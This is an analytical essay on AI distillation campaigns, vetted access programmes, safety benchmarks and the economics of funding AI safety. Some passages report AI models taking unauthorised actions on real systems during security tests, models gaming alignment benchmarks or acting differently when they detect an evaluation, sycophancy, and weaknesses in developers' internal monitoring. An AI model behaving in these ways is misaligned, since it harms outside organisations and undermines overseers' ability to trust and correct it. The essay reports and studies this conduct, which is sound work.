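Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. The company said it had identified all three with high confidence. It counted over 16 million exchanges, mostly aimed at coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts broke Anthropic's ban on training competitors and, because it doesn't sell access in China, its regional rules.

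In September, Anthropic (2026) reported much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |

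eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter in which Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba to two US senators. The letter covered 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, or about 640,000 a day, while the September figure is equivalent to more than 1.6 million a day. Alibaba may have copied more over the summer, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

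These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a competitor gained, because some of the traffic came from companies using Claude for their own research or passing on their customers' requests, and they may have trained on only part of it.

Three American security agencies make a stronger claim. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the five developers in the table and a sixth, StepFun, of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

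The advisory supports this with lists of the models each company copied and the skills it wanted, but it doesn't measure how much the copying helped. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a group of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the group includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the error is a reason to treat the details with care.

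China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It views distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

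American critics also accused Anthropic of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the reaction notably sceptical because Anthropic had recently settled with authors over pirated books. Developers who sell access to models are now in much the same position as the website owners whose text they collected. Both want to show their work to customers without letting competitors train on it.

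### Whether distillation explains the narrow gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three may have reasons to favour their own accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign helped.

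The gap between American and Chinese models offers a rough check on the effect of distillation. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, and the Institute for Progress found a lag of six and a half months in October 2026. If both used similar measures, the gap has barely changed while distillation has apparently grown enormously. This suggests that distillation has not closed the gap, though it may have kept the gap from widening as American companies bought more chips.

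Another check is to compare the Institute's figure with the roughly ten months that the American lead in training compute alone would imply. If distillation explained the whole difference, its contribution would be about three and a half months. The true contribution could be larger if Chinese developers' other methods are worse than American ones, or close to zero if they are better. The evidence fits "one factor among several" slightly better than "the main reason".

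Even a few months matter to a developer that has only that long to recover its costs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The value of distillation seems to lie largely in following each new model quickly.

### What it costs to keep distillers out

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training, but honest customers also lose something. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful but also gives everyone less to check. The agencies advise subtly altering answers for suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would pay full price for worse answers and might never find out.

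One developer's stricter safeguards may also push distillers towards a less strict developer. Zhipu first tried to improve its models' cybersecurity skills by learning from Anthropic's Fable. According to Anthropic, safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those were less well guarded. How well the skill is protected therefore depends largely on the least careful supplier, as with a file that many people hold.

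In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) writes that shutting out everyone would stop distillation, as with the export controls that briefly closed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Narrower restrictions face a large grey market in China, where students, academics and programmers also pay for American models. Their money sustains the market whether or not any developer is distilling, so Uren expects American restrictions to have little effect.

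Just Security argues that the companies responsible currently face almost no penalty, and recommends blacklisting them first and imposing full sanctions if they continue. These penalties would change the companies' incentives, which closing accounts does not. But the proposal depends on Washington's willingness to risk Chinese retaliation, such as limits on critical mineral exports. Uren doubts that Washington would take that risk, noting that the Trump administration had prepared to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies in June, including DeepSeek, and then held back.

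### Models for vetted users

A developer can choose which club members get access to its models' most dangerous skills by trust as well as by price. The main examples in 2026 come from cybersecurity, where the ability to find software flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they used it to search their own software for flaws and had found more than 10,000 by early June, when Anthropic widened the programme. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security professionals use other Claude models with fewer restrictions.

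Anthropic combined Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team (for people who test an organisation's security by attacking it with permission) and Specialized. All three include Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

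Verified members use the same Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 weights as other customers, but with less restrictive filters. For the general public, Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work, and it admits that this also blocks some harmless programming. The company can therefore run several clubs with different rules on one set of weights, which it could not do if customers held copies.

This arrangement lets a private company decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. The US government's cyberdefence agency, CISA, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the first partners, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even then it had no clear White House guidance on using the model. If a national agency can wait that long, a volunteer who maintains widely used free software could easily be overlooked.

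Some evidence suggests that restricted access has limited misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one, a case of distillation, involved models less capable than Mythos and Fable. But Mythos and Fable were available for only part of that period. Anthropic also reports only the misuse it detects, so misuse by a vetted user who avoided detection would not appear.

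The programme's benefits depend on what members do with their head start, which lasted only about five months before Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly caught up. After that, attackers could use Zhipu's model to find flaws that members had found but nobody had repaired.

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see fixing flaws, rather than finding them, as the real bottleneck. Suppose members report 5,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 1,000. After five months, 20,000 known flaws would be waiting for repair. Doubling the membership to report 10,000 a month would raise the backlog to 45,000 without fixing any more flaws.

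Adding chips therefore eases crowding on the servers but shifts it to the maintainers, whose time is also rival. An organisation that finds and fixes flaws in its own software adds little to their queue, while one that only sends reports to volunteers makes everyone else's reports wait longer. This is a good reason to admit maintainers first and to ask other applicants to say who will fix the flaws they find.

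## Safety knowledge and safety as separate goods

Knowing how to prevent harm from AI is different from preventing it, just as finding a software flaw is different from fixing it. People who call AI safety a public good may mean the research, the knowledge it produces or the lower risk that follows, and these are different goods.

Safety research needs scarce inputs. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Those staff could not examine another company during that time, and each of their roughly fifteen interviews took up an Anthropic employee's time. Anthropic supplied the tokens free, but producing them still occupied chips. Money helps with some of these shortages, and METR's *Updates* reports about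 $71 million in commitments raised over six months. But a developer can still refuse anyone access to an unreleased model.

Safety research findings, like training know-how, are nonrival but excludable while they stay secret. Lower risk is also nonrival, and for the worst harms it is hard to exclude anyone from it. If a filter stops someone from making a biological weapon, it protects the developer's competitors and people who have never used AI.

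Safety knowledge and safety may differ in whether they are excludable or rival. A developer can keep a safety method secret while everyone benefits from its use on that developer's models. Publishing the method doesn't make anyone safer until other developers apply it, which takes staff and chips. If a monitoring method adds 5% to the cost of running a model, a company that spends $4 billion a year running its models can read about the method for free but must pay $200 million a year to use it.

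Even a developer that has safety knowledge may fail to apply it. Anthropic paid for the research and built classifiers, programs that screen conversations, and has used them since May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the first eleven months the classifiers did not cover contractor chats.

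Some safety is also easy to sell. A check that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files protects only the customers who have it, so a developer can charge extra for it. Safety is most like a public good when it prevents harm that would spread to people who had no dealings with the developer.

### What the public good is supposed to be

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether calling AI safety a global public good helps governments cooperate. The paper, by 16 co-authors from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University, compares four international statements from 2024 and finds that each uses the term differently. At a meeting in Venice, the International Dialogues on AI Safety applied it to safety protocols and ways of verifying them. In the Manhattan Declaration, the public good was scientific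 understanding of AI, and in a Chinese working report it was the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included all of these, along with institutions and infrastructure.

After workshops with reviewers, Blomquist and colleagues listed seven candidates. Most are one of the three goods above or a mixture of them.

| Proposed public good | What it mostly consists of |
|---|---|
| Safe and controllable AI systems | Lower risk |
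| Shared knowledge of AI's abilities and risks | Knowledge |
| Effective governance | Knowledge of what works, plus staff and budgets |
| Fair access to the means of developing AI | Inputs, many of them rival |
| Human autonomy and dignity | Lower risk |
| Collective safety expertise | Knowledge, plus the experts' time |
| AI systems that serve humanity | Products, which their owners can restrict |

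The fourth candidate is the weakest. Every country can use the same training materials at once, but a data centre has too few chips to serve them all, even if it is called a public good.

Blomquist and colleagues concede that the tools for achieving safety may be "excludable or rivalrous", and they name compute, funding and specialised talent as both. They are less careful to separate safety knowledge from safety itself. They argue that safety is non-excludable because its benefits cross borders and because advances in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, eventually influence the whole field. The first reason concerns lower risk, but the second concerns knowledge, which could stay secret for years before it spreads.

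The report also describes several ways in which separate efforts can add up to a public good. Knowledge is closer to the "best shot" case, in which the best single effort is enough, since one laboratory's discovery can serve everyone. Lower risk is closer to the "weakest link" case, in which the least careful participant determines the result. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 2% chance. The total risk is about 2.9%. If the nine careful developers eliminated their risk entirely, it would still be 2%, while halving the tenth developer's risk would bring it down to 1.9%. A new safety discovery would therefore reduce the total risk only a little unless the tenth developer used it.

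That is one reason to take seriously the report's worry that if safety is everyone's task, the few companies and states that can build dangerous systems may feel less pressure to act. Blomquist and colleagues therefore see advantages in starting with national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power and aviation, and expanding them later. They also expect resistance from poorer countries that fear safety requirements will delay their use of AI.

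People can misuse the label "public good", because the economic definition doesn't settle who should pay. Clean air is a public good, yet governments make factories install filters. A government can likewise hold a developer responsible for the risks of its own models while treating basic safety research as a shared task, since no single company's conduct makes that research necessary.

### Who gains from a finding

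Some safety research makes a product more reliable, and customers pay for that. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised that, with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The next month its researchers published an explanation of why models make things up. Most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fund this work, even though it gave the explanation away.

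Evidence that a model is dangerous can reduce its owner's sales. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

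Finding these cases took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches, but found nothing else as serious.

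A developer also has reason to interpret such evidence favorably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

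Outside testers have no product to protect. Britain's AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October, after the damaging fact was public.

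Methods for preventing rare catastrophes mostly benefit people outside the company that uses them. Anthropic's biological safeguards are an example. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei listing them among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei says the company has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. He was defending Anthropic's record, so he had reason to stress the cost. But the safeguards surely do cost the company money, because the filters also block some legitimate biologists, while nearly everyone they protect has no dealings with the company.

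One method can belong to more than one of these groups. A system that monitors AI agents for unauthorised actions protects customers from ordinary accidents and might also catch an agent doing something catastrophic. Its developer would pay for the system to prevent accidents, and outsiders would get any protection from catastrophe for free.

### How far safety overlaps with capability

Because customers want reliable models, much safety work also makes a model more capable. Work on capabilities can also make a model safer, and a developer may then present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the safety tests of the time allowed this.

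They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

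ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. General capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

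| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
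| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the safety tests closely tracked capability. On some of the others, scores got worse as models improved. More capable models were more likely to flatter the user and to answer more weapons questions correctly. The weapons result is almost guaranteed by the test's design, since the test is an exam on dangerous biology with the scores reversed.

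The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

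These figures describe the models of 2024. They also compare different models, so they can't show whether a safety method improves a given model. Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that theorising about alignment is counterproductive, because a poor test of a property doesn't show that the property is unimportant. But their results give funders a reason to ask whether a problem will disappear anyway as models improve.

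Later tests separate the two better. In March 2025, several of the same researchers released MASK, which first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. OpenAI's work on guessing shows that a slightly more accurate model can give almost three times as many false answers. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong because it declined to answer the rest.

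More recent models have exposed another weakness in safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, where it worried that the model's ability to recognise a test weakened the results. Even a safety benchmark that correlates weakly with capability can mislead if a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation.

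### Why overlap helps funding and hinders sharing

Suppose a method that makes AI agents less likely to exceed their instructions costs $50 million to develop. It would add $80 million to the developer's profits if competitors lacked it, but only $20 million if they had it too. The developer will pay for the research and keep the method secret, since publishing it would turn a $30 million gain into a $30 million loss. Now suppose a method for preventing biological misuse adds nothing to profits. The developer would lose no sales by sharing it, but has no commercial reason to develop it.

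Sharing safety knowledge can also be risky for the public. If it helps a competitor's agents make fewer mistakes, the competitor can let them work longer without supervision, perhaps on training a more dangerous model. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement of safety and capability the "safety-capability paradox". They consider monitoring tools, incident procedures, transparency tools and shutdown mechanisms clearly separable from capability, but technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable AI closely tied to it.

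The sorting is hard to apply to whole fields. The report first cites interpretability as work that could enable riskier applications, and later as work that developers can credibly separate from capability. Each description may be true of some methods. A tool that only flags suspicious behaviour is of little use to a competitor, while one that shows why a model fails at long tasks may help the competitor build a better model. Before releasing a method, a developer could therefore ask how much it would improve a competitor's model, whether or not the method came from a safety team.

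For methods that fail this test, Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries. Either approach makes the knowledge a club good, which keeps most of its safety value if the members include every developer capable of building a dangerous model. Each additional member still adds security risk.

### Test sets as common-pool goods

Published safety knowledge is usually a public good, but published tests are an exception. A thousand developers can each run the same test once without making it less useful, but training a model on the test does make it less useful, because a model that has learned the answers can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

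METR uses a collection of tasks called HCAST to measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, according to METR, 64 of the HCAST tasks (about 34%) have public solutions and have therefore almost certainly entered training data. Transformer could not establish how many of the 64 were among the 97 tasks in METR's widely cited benchmark.

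The effect could be large. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks on a test but has also memorised the answers to 34% of them. If the memorised tasks are as hard as the rest on average, the model will score 67%, because it gets all of those and half of the others. A better model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has seen none of the answers will score lower.

Repeated use can also make a test less reliable, even if the developer never trains on it. If a developer tests 50 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, and each version has a true success rate of 50%, the best score will be about 61% through luck alone. Choosing the top-scoring version produces an apparent gain of 11 points but no real improvement.

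Each developer gains from a flattering score, while everyone who relies on the test bears the loss, much as in overfishing. Unlike a fish stock, the test can't recover by being left alone, because its answers stay published, so someone has to write new questions. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in every file to help developers filter the test out of their training data, but developers can ignore it, as web crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

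Test authors can also keep the questions private, which turns the test into a club good. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) drew on several evaluations it had not released. But outsiders can't check private questions for faults or repeat the measurement. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can still see the questions. Publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private is a reasonable compromise, though the test authors will still have to replace the private ones from time to time.

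### Evidence that developers withhold

Facts about a developer's own safeguards are nonrival but excludable, because the developer controls the records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all internal use of AI agents, but it omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data.

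Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the internal version of the report for METR. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. Some of the examples missing from the public report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

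Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. METR's reviewers have also publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Access therefore doesn't seem to have made the reviewers agree with Anthropic, although a reviewer who hopes to be invited back still has some reason to soften criticism.

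A developer can also mislead by rounding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

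How much a company withholds depends on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside these companies might escape control. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment concerned research speed, and evidence on that subject is training know-how as well as safety knowledge.

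Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public because the science is too young for anyone to rely on private judgement. Auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but no such rules exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop them only by criticising one another's evidence.

This argument supports publishing the size of a weakness more strongly than publishing its details. Suppose monitoring misses a fifth of what a company's agents do. Publishing that fraction tells the public a great deal and helps an attacker little, while publishing the command that switches off the monitor does the opposite. Software researchers often keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, and AI developers could do the same. METR staff have tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks each, and found new vulnerabilities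 at both.

Where secrecy is justified, an evaluator can at least disclose that something is missing, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Letting several evaluators see the private evidence would provide a check on each of them, but it would also give thieves more places to steal it from. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

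## Whether safety research is underprovided, and who could pay for it

An evaluator such as METR cannot charge everyone who is safer because of its work. It relies on donors, who have to guess how much the work is worth to everyone combined. Samuelson's theory of public goods gives the amount a society should buy, and so defines "too little" safety research.

### Samuelson's condition

Because the benefits of a public good add up across its users, Samuelson concluded that supply should grow until the last unit's benefits to all of them together equal its cost:

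MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is the marginal benefit to each user, and MC is the marginal cost.

Suppose five AI firms publish all their safety research and spend a total of G million dollars on it. Each firm gains 10 ln G, no matter which firms paid, and the public gains 450 ln G. Under these formulas, every doubling of spending brings the same gain, so each extra million is worth less than the one before. An extra million is worth 10/G to each firm and 450/G to the public.

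| Who decides | Condition | Total research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 10/G = 1 | 10 |
| The five firms together, for themselves | 50/G = 1 | 50 |
| Society, counting the public | 500/G = 1 | 500 |

A firm acting alone stops spending once the total from all firms reaches $10 million. If four firms have already spent $2.5 million each, the fifth spends nothing and still gets the full benefit, which is free-riding. More firms would not help, because fifty similar firms would also stop at a total of $10 million. Raising the total from $10 million to $500 million would cost $490 million and bring benefits of about $1,960 million, so society loses almost $1.5 billion in net benefits by leaving the decision to the firms.

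If each firm earns back 50 cents for every dollar it spends, perhaps because the research makes its own product more reliable, the next million costs it only half a million, and it keeps spending until 10/G = 0.5. Voluntary supply doubles to 20, which is still only 4% of the original right amount of 500. If the 50 cents is a real saving and not just profit taken from a competitor, research also becomes cheaper for society, so the right amount rises to 1,000 and the gap in dollars widens.

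A single government that acted for the whole public would buy 450 on its own, because that is where 450/G = 1. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might be a "privileged group" for AI safety, meaning participants who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. But if the public's gain were spread evenly over ten countries, each would stop buying once the total reached 45.

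### Best shots and weakest links

The example assumes that every dollar adds equally to one total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that free-riding works differently when efforts combine in other ways. Scott Barrett later applied similar categories to international problems, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) used them to analyse advanced AI.

With a "best shot" good such as a discovery, five firms that each spend 10 on the same method may spend 50 in total to learn what one could have learned for 10. Some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts works. The main problem is deciding who pays, since nobody has to force the other firms to use a good idea.

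With a "weakest link" good, the firms' gains would depend on the lowest of their five budgets. A firm that cut its own budget would reduce its own protection, so it would no longer benefit from free-riding. Each firm would spend up to 10 if it were confident that the others would do the same, and 10 each is also the best level for the five firms jointly.

The firms still spend less than is best for the public. Raising the lowest budget by one now costs 5, because all five firms must each spend one more, so the best level is where 500/g = 5, or 100 each. The firms will not go beyond 10 each without rules or payment. If one firm can afford only 2, the others will also spend only 2 unless they help it.

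Barrett adds two kinds of good that depend on agreement more than money. Mutual restraint, where everyone refrains from something such as testing nuclear weapons, is hard to enforce. Coordination, where everyone adopts the same standard, such as for measuring time, largely enforces itself once enough countries take part.

| Safety work | How efforts combine | Main need |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an alignment method | Best shot | Money and skilled researchers |
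| Searching many models for unknown flaws | Total effort | Money and access |
| Monitoring every model that could cause a catastrophe | Weakest link | A common minimum, inspections, sometimes subsidies |
| Holding back a model until it passes agreed tests | Mutual restraint | Enforcement |
| Reporting incidents in a common format | Coordination | Agreement on the format |

Deployment standards therefore belong in more than one row. Agreeing on how to run a test is fairly easy, but a developer that fails the test loses sales if it delays deployment and a competitor doesn't. AI Impacts similarly treats the technical problem of controlling very capable AI as a best-shot good, which some government would probably pay for if there were no race.

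*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in October that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. Such a body could set common formats quickly. Its value for monitoring and restraint depends on whether the least careful developers join, and a national body has no power over developers in other countries.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

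Applying Samuelson's condition to a catastrophe requires valuing the lives it would end. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values each life at about $10 million, as American regulators do for safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

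In his model, a person who stands for the whole society gives up a share s of income for several years. The spending lowers the chance of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of the period. The best share satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With values he considers low (δ = 1%, η = 0.01 and V = 180), the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

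The full version lets returns diminish as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending (x = 0), the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's whole GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
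| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million–$15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |

In Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he changes one input at a time, the share ranges from 5.9%, if money could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. In 10 million simulations with random inputs, the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

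These answers look much too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in single years of consumption and includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but counts the lost consumption only once.

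Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline then justifies no spending, and the risk would have to be 5% to justify spending 8.3% of GDP, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 0.5%. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was also 5%, or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not for a single decade.

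A much smaller budget is easier to defend. Spending $10 billion a year for ten years would cost about $300 per American, which is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1/330 of a 1% risk. Nobody has demonstrated that $100 billion of research would do this, but the required reduction is modest, and the calculation ignores the benefit to everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more government spending on catastrophic risks, without giving special weight to the distant future.

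### What the field spends now

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Adding up the amounts for the thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a rough total for philanthropy.

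| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, own figures | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| Coefficient Giving, public grant lists | $409 million | | Two funds' grants, including some outside those three areas |
| Thirteen funders | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion | Grants for AI safety, with some money counted twice |

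The 2026 total of $1.85 billion includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its target. Without these two amounts, the total is about $1.4 billion. Even the full total is only 0.006% of American GDP.

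The most serious omission is AI companies' spending on their own safety research, for which no reliable public total exists. The companies also decide what counts as safety research.

Counts of people working on AI safety depend just as much on the definition. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full time, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. A participant in a 2026 online discussion extrapolated this to 1,400. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that even this was probably too low, because McAleese had missed some company staff and many academics.

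Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used a much broader definition and counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research. A field of 1,100 people could hardly have written 5,000 articles a year, so most of the authors must have been people McAleese did not count. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist.

### Private reasons to invest in safety

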